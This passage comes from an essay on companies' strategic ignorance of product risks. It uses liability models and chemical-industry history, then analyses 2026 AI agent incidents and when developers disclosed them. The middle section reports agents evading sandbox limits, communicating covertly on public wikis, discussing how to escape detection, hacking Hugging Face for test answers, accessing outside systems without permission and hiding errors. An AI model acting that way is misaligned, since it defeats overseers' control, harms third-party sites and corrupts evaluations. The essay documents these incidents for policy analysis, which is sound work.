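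Testing was much more common where regulators demanded it. Some of the difference may exist because companies design drugs and pesticides to affect living things and need to study those effects. The table also doesn't show that manufacturers avoided testing because they feared lawsuits. They may have avoided it because testing is expensive and competitors selling the same chemical benefit from the results without paying. Wagner acknowledged that nobody seemed to have systematically studied how liability rules affect testing for delayed harms.

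Wagner (2004) later argued that when the stakes are high, companies also pay to discredit public research that suggests their activities are harmful. A company that avoids doing its own research might still have to respond to research by others.

Strategic ignorance can arise without anyone ordering a cover-up. Wagner discusses a study that found that nine companies divided design work among many departments, so managers could mistakenly assume that someone else had tested for safety. By the time a delayed harm appears, the responsible manager may also have moved to another job. *Catastrophic Liability* cites research on Japan's nuclear industry, where governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" beneath formal compliance with the rules.

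The comparison with chemicals is limited because cancer can appear decades after exposure and has many possible causes, whereas a cyberattack does its damage quickly and usually leaves logs. Wagner accepts that ignorance may offer less protection when harm is immediate. Frontier developers also test their models extensively, partly because customers want to know what the models can do.

More plausibly, a developer would avoid particular tests. For example, it might measure a chatbot's coding ability in detail but never study whether months of conversation make vulnerable users more isolated. That harm would be slow and have many other possible causes, so a victim would struggle to prove it without the developer's own research.

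### What a test costs the company that runs it

The hazard from the negligence example shows why a company might avoid a test that would benefit society. The hazard has a 10% chance of being present and, if present, a 50% chance of causing $100 million of harm. A $1 million test always finds the hazard, and a $30 million fix always works. If the company hasn't tested, courts hold it liable in 30% of accidents.

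Without a test, the expected harm to society is

0.10 × 0.50 × $100 million = $5 million

The company expects to pay only 30% of that:

0.30 × $5 million = $1.5 million

If the company tests, it always pays for the test and has a 10% chance of having to pay for the fix:

$1 million + 0.10 × $30 million = $4 million

Testing therefore saves society $1 million on average, but costs the company $2.5 million more than not testing.

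The company could also test, find the hazard and leave it in place. But plaintiffs would probably obtain the result, and if the company then lost every case, it would expect to pay $50 million, so it would rather pay $30 million for the fix. If it could keep the result secret and still lose only 30% of cases, it would expect to pay $15 million and would leave the hazard in place. Plaintiffs' power to demand documents therefore gives a company a reason to fix a hazard it knows about, but also a reason not to test for one.

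Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm its product causes no matter how careful it was. Not testing would then cost the full $5 million, so the company would choose to test, at a cost of $4 million. The table compares this with some other changes.

| Rule | Expected cost of not testing | Expected cost of testing and fixing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts hold an untested company liable in 30% of accidents | $1.5 million | $4 million | Not testing |
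| The same rule, but someone else pays for the test | $1.5 million | $3 million | Not testing |
| Strict liability | $5 million | $4 million | Testing |
| Strict liability, but the company can pay at most $70 million | $3.5 million | $4 million | Not testing |

Offering the company a free test changes nothing, because most of the cost comes from having to act on the result. Without strict liability, testing would be cheaper than not testing only if courts held untested companies liable in more than 80% of accidents.

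Strict liability also works only if the company can pay. In this example it needs at least $80 million, and the worst AI accidents could cost far more than any developer has. The nuclear industry has a similar problem. *Catastrophic Liability* explains that US law caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry, but the damage could exceed that cap.

The quality of the test matters too. If it finds a proportion d of hazards, and strict liability makes the company pay for accidents caused by the rest, testing costs

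$1 million + 0.10 × [d × $30 million + (1 − d) × $50 million]

This comes to $6 million minus d × $2 million, so the test is worth running only if it catches more than half of the hazards. That is a demanding standard for current AI evaluations because red teams often miss faults.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A legislator might respond by requiring companies to disclose whatever they find. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that such a duty could lead companies to find less. In its model, each company decides whether to pay for information about its product's risk. If disclosure is voluntary, a company can hide a bad result, as in Dye's model, because customers don't know whether it tested.

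For example, a product might earn $25 million if customers know it is safe, $1 million if they know it is dangerous, and $9 million if they have no information. A test is equally likely to find that the product is safe or dangerous. If the company must publish the result, it expects to earn $13 million after testing, so the test is worth $4 million. If it can hide a bad result and look like a company that hasn't tested, it expects to earn $17 million, so the test is worth $8 million. If the test costs $6 million, the company will run it only if it can hide a bad result.

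Customers who distrust silence make testing more attractive. If they value any silent company's product at $5 million instead of $9 million, a company that hasn't tested loses $4 million, and a voluntary test becomes worth $10 million.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule could be better for society. Mandatory disclosure reveals more from each test, but voluntary disclosure leads to more tests and so to more good results that customers can rely on. That benefit is less reassuring for catastrophic risks, where the bad results matter most. But the risk in their basic model is fixed, while a real developer that found a fault might repair it, so even a secret test could make its own customers safer.

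The conflict would disappear if the government could require companies to run every useful test and disclose the results. But regulators don't know enough to identify all of those tests. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of US bicycle manufacturers, who must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

In the same analysis, a negligence rule leaves the result much the same, because companies take the care the law requires and so avoid having to pay. Under strict liability, mandatory disclosure makes no difference to customers, since the company compensates them for any harm. Companies still set prices that reflect the risks they know about, but a rival whose model has the same fault would learn nothing about it from the compensation or the price.

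In *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, Friehe and Schulte add a regulator who must approve products. They find that a company may investigate too little when it is not fully liable for the harm. It may also investigate too much, even under full liability, so stricter liability does not automatically produce the right amount of testing.

### Late reports from the chemical industry

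Since the 1970s, the US Toxic Substances Control Act has required a company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* explains that the rule responded to concern that manufacturers had not promptly disclosed dangers, such as evidence that vinyl chloride caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

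The duty applies to information a company has, so a company that has none has nothing to report. Wagner observed that a manufacturer that reported a danger could expect a demand for more tests or lengthy proceedings over restrictions on the product, while one that had avoided investigating would probably escape both.

By 1991 the EPA had concluded that some companies were also failing to report studies they already had. They had explained away worrying results by weighing them against other evidence, when the law required them to report first. Companies complained that heavy fines discouraged them from searching their old files. The agency then offered a one-time settlement, set out in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991). Companies that signed up would audit their files and pay $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans and $6,000 for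 any other late study, up to $1 million in total. In return, they would face no further civil penalties under the reporting rule for those studies.

The cap made it cheap for companies to report all their late studies. A company with no human studies would reach the cap at its 167th report and pay nothing for the rest. If it reported 1,000 late studies, it would pay an average of $1,000 per study. The EPA (1991) later offered extensions to companies with many records to review.

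*Toxic Deception*, by the journalists Dan Fagin and Marianne Lavelle, reports that companies submitted more than 10,000 studies. The EPA Alumni Association counts over 20,000 substantial-risk submissions since 1977. The two figures may use different units, but they suggest that the programme brought in a large share of all the EPA has received under the rule.

This is strong evidence that companies can hold a great deal of unreported risk information and that lower penalties can lead them to report it. It is weaker evidence of deliberate concealment, because the reporting standard was ambiguous. A company that was unsure whether it had to report an old study might have paid $6,000 to avoid a larger fine later.

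The programme also left some obstacles in place. The settlement covered only claims under the reporting rule, so it did not protect companies from lawsuits by people who had been harmed. Companies could also ask the EPA to keep a chemical's identity confidential and give the public only a generic name. A doctor might then learn that some member of a family of chemicals caused tumours, but not whether a patient had worked with it. An amnesty also can't provide results from studies that nobody ran. *Toxic Ignorance* (Environmental Defense Fund, 1997) reported that six years after the programme began, the simplest safety facts were still unavailable for most of the important chemicals in US commerce.

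### What lawsuits and insurers bring to light

A decentralist can reply that lawsuits also uncover risk information. In the 1990s, litigation by US states forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents. Companies can be liable for failing to warn people about a known danger, and Polinsky and Shavell cite such disputes over drugs, medical devices and cars. Injured people and their lawyers have a reason to search, so no regulator has to know in advance where to look.

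Lawsuits usually start after the harm, though, and the tobacco documents came out decades too late for many smokers. A company can also settle a case before the evidence becomes public, and Polinsky and Shavell cite research on companies that do this to keep the harmfulness of their products secret.

Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. Besides financial penalties, they want a court to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, Claims Journal reports. To satisfy such an order, OpenAI would have to produce evidence of alignment before building the models.

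New European rules will make it harder for a company to benefit from its own silence. They apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*. A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence, including training data and test reports, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*. A&O Shearman's *Update on product liability law* adds that if the defendant refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. In technically complex cases, especially those involving AI, an injured person will need to show only that a defect or causal link is probable. In the testing example, these rules would raise the share of accidents in which an untested company has to pay, though perhaps not to 80%.

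These powers are narrower than those of US courts. McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* says that Germany's draft law requires claimants to first present enough evidence to make their case plausible. A court could then order a company to compile a new document from data it controls, but it could not obtain the result of a test the company never ran. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) proposes using liability rules to make companies investigate what they have chosen not to know.

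*Catastrophic Liability* is more optimistic about the existing incentives, arguing that careful safety records reduce a developer's liability because the developer can use them to prove it acted responsibly. Research on the nuclear industry, including work with judges, lawyers and insurers, supports this view. Wagner's chemical manufacturers seem to be a counterexample, but both accounts can be right, because records help a company that fixed the dangers it found and hurt one that sold the product anyway. Some AI faults have no known reliable fix, so a developer that documents one must either delay the model or release it knowing that the record could be used as evidence against it.

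Even before anyone is hurt, insurers can give developers a financial reason to test their models by refusing to cover untested ones or charging more for them. Nuclear insurers already judge operators on how well they manage risk, as well as on whether they meet the legal minimum. Insurers normally keep what they learn about a client confidential. But an insurer that covered several AI developers could find a fault at one of them and require the others to check for it, without revealing the source. The developer's lawyers would first have to let the insurer see the evidence, and Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers often withheld investigators' findings from insurers after cyberattacks.

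## The AI incidents of 2026 and how they came to light

Several times in 2026, AI agents acted on other people's websites and servers in ways the agents' developers had not intended. An *agent* is an AI system that works through a task by itself, for instance by running programs or opening web pages. Researchers, journalists and the developers have since dated many of these incidents, so we can compare when a developer learned of a problem with when everyone else did.

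A long delay does not prove that a developer hid anything, because the delay has two parts:

delay = time until the developer notices + time from noticing to publishing

Concealment in the ordinary sense can happen only in the second part, and even then the developer may instead be investigating, warning the victims first, or deciding whether the incident is serious enough to report. A developer could also deliberately lengthen the first part by not looking, but weak monitoring would have the same effect.

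### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI had agents working on research questions under a time limit. The researchers who later uncovered the episode think the company allowed these agents to read the web but not post on it. The agents found that they could still post on some old community-edited websites, and used them to share answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) dates the agents' first test messages to May 11. On May 24 the agents started posting on DseWiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers. A moderator noticed the posts on June 2 and cleaned up what looked like spam. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16, stopped on June 22, and returned on July 1 and 2.

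Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have recognized the messages for what they were until late August. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader turned AI researcher, were then searching the open web for agents doing things they shouldn't. According to Willison, their team asked an AI model which kinds of website such agents might be able to write to, then checked its suggestions. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, points out that nobody had tipped the team off and they were not auditing OpenAI's systems.

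The evidence linking the agents to OpenAI was circumstantial but fairly strong. About half the accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI employees also appeared to have visited the site repeatedly. The researchers shared their report with Reuters, and Seetharaman and Satter made the episode public on September 4 in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. OpenAI told Reuters it could not respond to a report it had not seen, as Reuters and the researchers had both refused to show it the text.

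OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents* quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. OpenAI added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, its term for unintended AI behaviour, that appears during training or testing. The company did not immediately answer when Reuters asked why it had waited, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026).

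News reports and officials have given different counts of the agents' messages. Seetharaman and Satter reported more than 15,000 edits, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki. US Senator Richard Blumenthal cited nearly 20,000 posts in a letter to OpenAI. The 13,000 figure covers only the busiest week, and "more than 15,000" is a minimum, so neither contradicts the higher counts. The remaining differences probably come from what each source counted. The researchers had to rebuild deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, and the agents had made backup copies of some pages, so counting every version gives a larger total.

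Even the lowest count is far more than the about 20 edits the site had received in the previous decade. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* also reports that the agents posted under 3,700 different names over six weeks.

### When OpenAI knew about the wiki

OpenAI did not say in its statement when it learned of the activity. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks before September 4 and had kept quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. The researchers suspect that someone at the company knew much earlier. They observed that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after people or systems tied to OpenAI visited the wiki. Blumenthal (2026) cites their suggestion that OpenAI knew by June and cut off the agents' access.

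Both accounts could be right. An engineer might have stopped a misbehaving test in June without telling any executive, and senior officials might have heard about it only in August. If the researchers are right, about 75 days passed between the end of the main activity and OpenAI's statement.

Reuters also reported a dispute inside OpenAI. Four people said some investigators had wanted to look more closely at a wider pattern of agent activity, and that others, including legal advisers, had resisted. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that "claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false".

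This denial concerns only the legal team and a single incident, whereas the sources described resistance from several people to a broader inquiry. If the sources are right, the resistance may be an example of strategic ignorance, because a wider search could have produced evidence for regulators and plaintiffs. But the sources are anonymous, and people might have resisted for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of staff after the breach. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message*, makes the stronger claim that executives pressured employees to keep quiet, which the Reuters article does not report.

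OpenAI had at least one good opportunity to mention the wiki. On August 10, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked how often its models had gained unauthorized access to the internet during training or testing. Casar (2026) complains that the company's August 31 reply acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote but declined to describe or count them. If OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks, they knew about it when the company sent that reply. But the footnote may refer only to the early stages of the Hugging Face case. OpenAI could also have reasoned that the question did not cover the wiki, because the agents involved had permission to use the web.

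OpenAI did report the wiki to one authority. Nolan writes that the European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received an incident report, but would not say when the report arrived. If it arrived before September 4, OpenAI had told the Commission confidentially but not the public. If it arrived later, the researchers probably prompted it.

SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI has acknowledged not disclosing the episode publicly. On the evidence so far, the company knew and withheld the information, at least for the last few weeks, but its reason is uncertain. The lack of a standard could have contributed, since a company without a rule has to decide each case separately. Executives may also have preferred not to add to the crisis over Hugging Face. OpenAI also said that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and did not belong in a report on that breach, which seems fair.

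The lack of an industry-wide standard is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI did not tell the people affected. OpenAI did not need one to tell the operator of DseWiki, who had spent hours cleaning up, where the messages were coming from. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters on September 9 that OpenAI had not been in touch.

Willison finds a cover-up hard to believe because the evidence was on public websites the whole time. This is a reasonable objection to the theory that OpenAI carefully planned to hide the episode. But the messages had been public since May, and even the moderator who deleted them did not learn where they came from, so someone at OpenAI might have thought nobody would find out. OpenAI may also have considered the episode minor and not thought about hiding it.

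### The breach of Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face became public much faster, partly because the victim noticed it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a detailed timeline. On May 12 an agent left a note for other agents on one of OpenAI's internal servers, and on May 26 agents first used that server to reach the internet without permission. By July 4 they had overloaded it. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and the company then resumed its cybersecurity tests. The agents soon reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to a test.

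Fortune (2026) dates the agents' entry to July 9. In OpenAI's timeline, the agents attacked an application at another cloud company that day, found login details for Hugging Face on July 10, and were running commands on its servers by July 11. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Its co-founder Clement Delangue later said the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

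A security alert at OpenAI on July 19 started an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and published its role on July 21. OpenAI took more than a week to notice the breach and about a day to disclose it, so the delay was mostly due to poor detection.

OpenAI's quick disclosure is not strong evidence that it would have been equally open if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. By July 20 Hugging Face, the victim, had already published its account and suspected a frontier lab, so OpenAI would have taken a considerable risk by staying silent.

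The earlier events are harder to classify because some people at OpenAI knew about them. One team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who responded to the server's failure in July did not know about the message board or its significance. Casar adds that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, and that the company let its evaluations continue each time. The risk information was inside the company but had not reached the people who could have stopped the tests, and nobody had to suppress it for this to happen.

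The public first heard about the May events on August 6, about ten weeks after the team had noticed them, when OpenAI executives described them at a security conference in Las Vegas. OpenAI may not have understood their importance until it investigated the breach, in which case it was slow to recognize this but published fairly quickly once it had. However, Blumenthal cites an OpenAI employee's remark, reported in Time, that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. It is unclear from the remark how serious those incidents were or how many people knew about them.

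OpenAI also let outsiders examine the breach. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at the company's offices. They state that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions beyond those the report mentions, and that they took no payment from the company. This was more access than most companies would give after an embarrassing failure. But they concentrated on July 7 to 13, and the earlier incidents in training were outside their scope, so the investigation could not show whether the breach was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI later dismissed two of its employees who had worked on the case, for disputed reasons.

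### The search for more websites

Other people began finding more of the agents' messages within hours of the report on DseWiki. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases the first agents had used. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how he and other volunteers shared their finds in an online group called Swarmchasers.

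By September 9, six sets of investigators had shared findings with Reuters or the public. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, could not verify every claim, but all the investigators they spoke to counted more than 10 additional sites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, Von Arx's group counted 23, and the Swarmchasers counted 14. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported at least 12. The lists were compiled separately, using different methods and standards of proof, so adding the counts together would not give a meaningful total.

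The sites included web services at two universities and a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Most of the traces were small. Satter and Seetharaman describe the behaviour as in some ways closer to spam than to hacking. In one of the more worrying cases, agents collected access codes that people had carelessly left online and used them to download crime statistics from an FBI site, although those statistics were already public.

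OpenAI probably knew about some of these sites before Reuters reported them, since its statement of September 5 said that agents had written to "several internet sites", without listing them. When Reuters asked how many sites there were and why OpenAI had said nothing for months, the company did not answer directly, but said it was reviewing its agents' activity more broadly and had found nothing as serious or as large as the Hugging Face breach. It is still unclear whether OpenAI knew about any particular site on the researchers' lists.

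### Incidents that the developers reported

On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents under a new framework for reporting misalignment. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems had hidden errors. Its summary does not date the incidents, so it is hard to tell how quickly OpenAI disclosed them. The framework appeared 12 days after the report on the wiki. That timing is consistent with both OpenAI's explanation that it had lacked a standard and a response to bad publicity.

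On July 30, Anthropic had disclosed three similar cases, in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. The search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case while preparing material for METR. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published on September 9, dates this case to January.

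For about seven months, Anthropic held a record of the fourth incident without knowing what it contained. It published the case at most about six weeks after finding it. It then searched 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The company found no other incident of similar or greater severity. Even a developer that wants to report everything has to find the evidence first, and Anthropic found it only because an outside organization was going to look at the transcripts.

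Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, covers a larger set of less serious actions. In some of them, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites or got around limits on its access to data. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the US. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but did not name the organizations. It said that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems and that they had asked not to be named. These reasons are credible because Anthropic shared the information with the people who could fix the problem.

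Most of the public attention went to a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted through a Philadelphia police website. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on July 18 the model was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a form saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic told the police on October 7, and the police made the incident public two days later, on the day Anthropic published its report.

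The police therefore waited 81 days for an explanation. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after Claude sent it. If the report is correct, Anthropic learned of the tip after September 18 and notified the police within 19 days, so most of the delay came before the company knew.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was the first to disclose another set of incidents. On August 4 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions beyond the scope of its cybersecurity tests and had affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 test runs. A letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar notes that the institute also reported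 two unsanctioned actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had run the tests itself, so it did not rely on either company to learn what the models had done. It also had reason to be embarrassed, because it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, a practice it has since ended.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it became public | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
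| German wiki (OpenAI) | May 24 to July 2 | Unknown; perhaps June, and reportedly weeks before September 4 | September 4 | Outside researchers and Reuters; OpenAI confirmed it on September 5 |
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | From July 9–11 | July 20, though one team saw related activity in late May | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Further websites (OpenAI) | May to July | Unknown, but at least partly by September 5 | From September 4; Reuters report on September 9 | Outside researchers and journalists |
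| Six incidents (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | September 16 | OpenAI |
| Fourth cybersecurity incident (Anthropic) | January | August | September 9 | Anthropic |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | July 18 | Reportedly after September 18 | October 9 | Police and Anthropic, after Anthropic told the police |
| Other actions in the October report (Anthropic) | Unknown | Unknown | October 9 | Anthropic |
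| UK tests of Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Unknown | Unknown | August 4 | UK AI Security Institute |

The table is a poor guide to which company's models are safer, because a developer that reports more incidents will seem to have more of them. METR's list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has the same problem. It includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's recent system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, a difference that may reflect how much each company publishes. If readers treat such counts as a ranking, every developer has a reason to report less.

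### What outsiders managed to find

Decentralists can find a good deal of support in these events. A small group of researchers uncovered the wiki episode without a subpoena, a tip or any access to OpenAI. Hugging Face found and announced its own breach. Journalists found people inside OpenAI who would talk, and members of Congress publicly questioned the company. No central body assigned any of this work, and a planner probably would not have thought to search abandoned wikis.

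The search for further websites is the clearest example of decentralized discovery. Within five days of the first researchers publishing their data, at least five other groups had found more sites. They used methods that the first group had not tried, and many of their results overlapped, which made the findings more credible. OpenAI published its new framework the following week.

Anthropic's first report may be another example. It came nine days after OpenAI admitted its role at Hugging Face. That admission may have prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, though the timing alone does not prove it.

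The same episode also shows how OpenAI's silence delayed the search. The volunteers made quick progress because they had specific details to search for, such as names and phrases. Stan argues that OpenAI had been publishing categories of risk while withholding specific instances. For example, it had disclosed that its new Astra model sometimes tried to evade oversight. The owner of a small website can't do much with such a general warning, but could search the site's logs for a message that agents had left elsewhere. If OpenAI had published the details when the main activity ended in June, the search could have started more than two months earlier.

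### Incidents that leave no public trace

The researchers had some luck, because many of the agents used names that pointed to OpenAI and the agents chose a wiki that kept a public history of every edit. The wiki was so quiet, and the agents wrote so much, that anyone who looked could see something was wrong. Some of the agents discussed how to avoid detection, and more capable agents might be better at avoiding it.

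Finding a trace is also easier than identifying its source. Axios notes that the volunteers had not connected most of the new sites to any company, because they could read the messages but not see who was running the agents. DseWiki's moderator saw the posts in June and treated them as spam. The Philadelphia police had the false tip from July but learned that an AI had written it only when Anthropic told them. In each case, the people affected had the evidence but needed the developer's records to understand it.

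Von Arx said of the further websites, "We have no idea how much is out there." The overlap between different groups' lists could give a rough estimate. Suppose that 9 of the 18 sites on Yoon's list were also among the 23 on the list from Von Arx's group. That group would then have found half of Yoon's sites. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 23 sites would be about half of the total:

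18 × 23 / 9 = 46

The overlap of 9 is made up for this example. Even with the true figure, the estimate would probably be too low, because many investigators searched for the same names and phrases from DseWiki and so tended to find the same sites. It would also leave out anything the agents did where outsiders couldn't look.

The Hugging Face case began on a server inside OpenAI, where agents exchanged messages for weeks. Outsiders could not have found these messages by searching the web. They learned about them because the agents later attacked another company, which led OpenAI to investigate and publish. If the agents had stayed on that server, the public might never have heard about the messages. No published account suggests that an outsider noticed Anthropic's January incident before the company did, even though the model had entered someone else's system.

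This biases what the public knows. Outsiders may discover an incident that affects someone else's website, but an incident that stays inside a company becomes public only if the company or its staff report it. That gap will grow if developers reserve their strongest models for internal use. Rep. Greg Casar's office complained in the press release *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that Anthropic had not answered a question about how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorized container. OpenAI did not answer a similar question from Casar either. Anthropic's October report describes a selection of incidents from internal use, which does not show how many there were in total. METR acknowledges in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents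 that companies did not report or did not catch.

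## Whether concealment is a knowledge problem or an incentive problem

OpenAI's silence about the German wiki looks like an incentive problem, because people at the company knew about the episode and could avoid more bad publicity by saying nothing. Anthropic's January incident looks more like a knowledge problem, because nobody read the record in the company's files until August.

The difference affects what critics of decentralized discovery can claim. Hayek argued that planners fail because nobody can collect the knowledge they need. If concealment is also a knowledge problem, decentralized discovery has the same defect as planning. If it is an incentive problem, a better rule might fix it, and an authority might obtain the missing evidence just by demanding it.

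### Planners with perfect motives

Austrian school economists separate knowledge problems from incentive problems by assuming that planners have the best possible motives and asking whether they would still fail. Kirzner (1984), in *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem*, argues that they would, because planners would not know what knowledge they lacked.

Kirzner gives the example of a person who needs to speak to Z and looks for Z's telephone number. The search could succeed and still be pointless, because Z may be in the same room or may be the wrong person to ask, or the number may already be on a list beside the telephone. People can decide how much effort to spend filling a gap they know about, but they can't plan a search for something they don't know they lack. Central planners are in a worse position because they depend on what everyone else knows. They may realize that useful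 information exists somewhere, but that gives them no clue where to look.

Kirzner thinks markets cope with this problem through mistakes in prices. When people fail to coordinate, the resulting prices create an opportunity for profit, which draws attention to the failure even though no plan would have directed it there.

Don Lavoie, who studied under Kirzner, extended the argument to governments that steer only part of an economy. According to an Econlib essay on his 1985 book, he thought such governments could not foresee how everyone outside their control would react. He also thought a supercomputer smarter than any human would achieve more in competition with others than by running a single plan.

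Boettke and Leeson, in *Socialism*, write that Mises assumed planners had good motives because he wanted to avoid an argument about their character and to show that lack of information was enough to defeat them. A reader's comment at Econlib (2006) suggests that an argument based on selfishness would not have persuaded socialists, who expected people to serve the common interest after the revolution. Liberty Fund (2013) explains that the economist James Buchanan took the opposite approach, asking whether political actors who had the necessary knowledge would have the incentives to use it well.

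The Austrian method also provides a test for AI, which is whether the missing information would turn up if the developer had perfect motives. A developer that cared only about the public would have told the host of DseWiki where the strange messages were coming from, but it still could not have told anyone how a model would behave in untested conditions. By this test, withholding evidence is purely an incentive problem, and Hayek's argument does not apply to it.

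### Which problem did more harm under socialism

Bryan Caplan thinks Austrian economists put too much weight on knowledge. In *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, published on Bet On It, he argues that no socialist economy ever suffered only from a lack of economic calculation. Some countries had hardly used such calculation before they collectivized their farms, so he mostly blames bad incentives for the damage that followed.

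Caplan's best example is a set of Soviet experiments that paid small teams of farm workers according to their harvest. In one, ten people could triple the yield of land that 80 had normally worked at various times. In another, labour productivity was 20 times higher than on neighbouring farms. The authorities ended the experiments and imprisoned Ivan Khudenko, who was behind the largest one. He died in prison. A Soviet journalist explained that "if Khudenko was right, the entire agricultural leadership was wrong".

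Khudenko's fate suggests that the Soviets did know how to improve incentives, contrary to two of Caplan's critics, who had argued that the underlying problem was a lack of knowledge. The size of the experimental teams' gains is less certain, since the teams may have attracted unusually able workers. But the case closely resembles concealment by a company, because the result existed and the people who could have spread it had reputations to protect.

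Boettke and Leeson reply with the example of War Communism, the period from 1918 to 1921 when Lenin's government tried to replace money and markets with central accounting. Output fell far below its pre-war level. Boettke and Leeson quote Lenin, Trotsky and Bukharin on the need for exact accounting, and find that the planners hardly seem to have worried about incentives. This is weak evidence that incentives mattered less than knowledge, because people who expected socialism to change human motives had little reason to write about incentives.

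Boettke and Leeson see no reasonable way to separate the harm done by the knowledge problem from the harm done by the incentive problem, and they consider the two closely related in practice. A single missing test result is easier to classify than the failure of an economy, because an investigator can ask who had the result and when.

### Rules that make honesty pay

The distinction between knowledge and incentive problems is less sharp in mechanism design, the study in economics of how rules affect what people do and reveal. In *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) credits Hayek with the idea that economists should compare institutions as ways of communicating scattered information. In 1972 Leonid Hurwicz asked what incentive people have to communicate it. Rules are *incentive compatible* if each person does best by reporting honestly and following instructions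 when everyone else does too.

Suppose an official asks a developer whether its new model passed a safety test. If the developer says yes, it can release the model immediately and earn $100 million. If it says no, it must first repair the model, and the delay reduces its earnings to $40 million. Unlike the firms in Dye's model, which can stay silent but can't lie, this developer can lie. If its model failed, it gains $60 million by saying the model passed. The official will therefore hear the same answer from every developer and learn nothing.

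The official could audit some reports at random and fine developers that lied. Honesty then pays if

H ≥ G − p × F

where H is what a developer with a failed test earns by admitting it, G is what it earns by lying, p is the chance of an audit, and F is the fine. The table shows the effect of different rules when the official audits one report in four.

| Rule | Earnings from honesty | Expected earnings from lying | Does honesty pay? |
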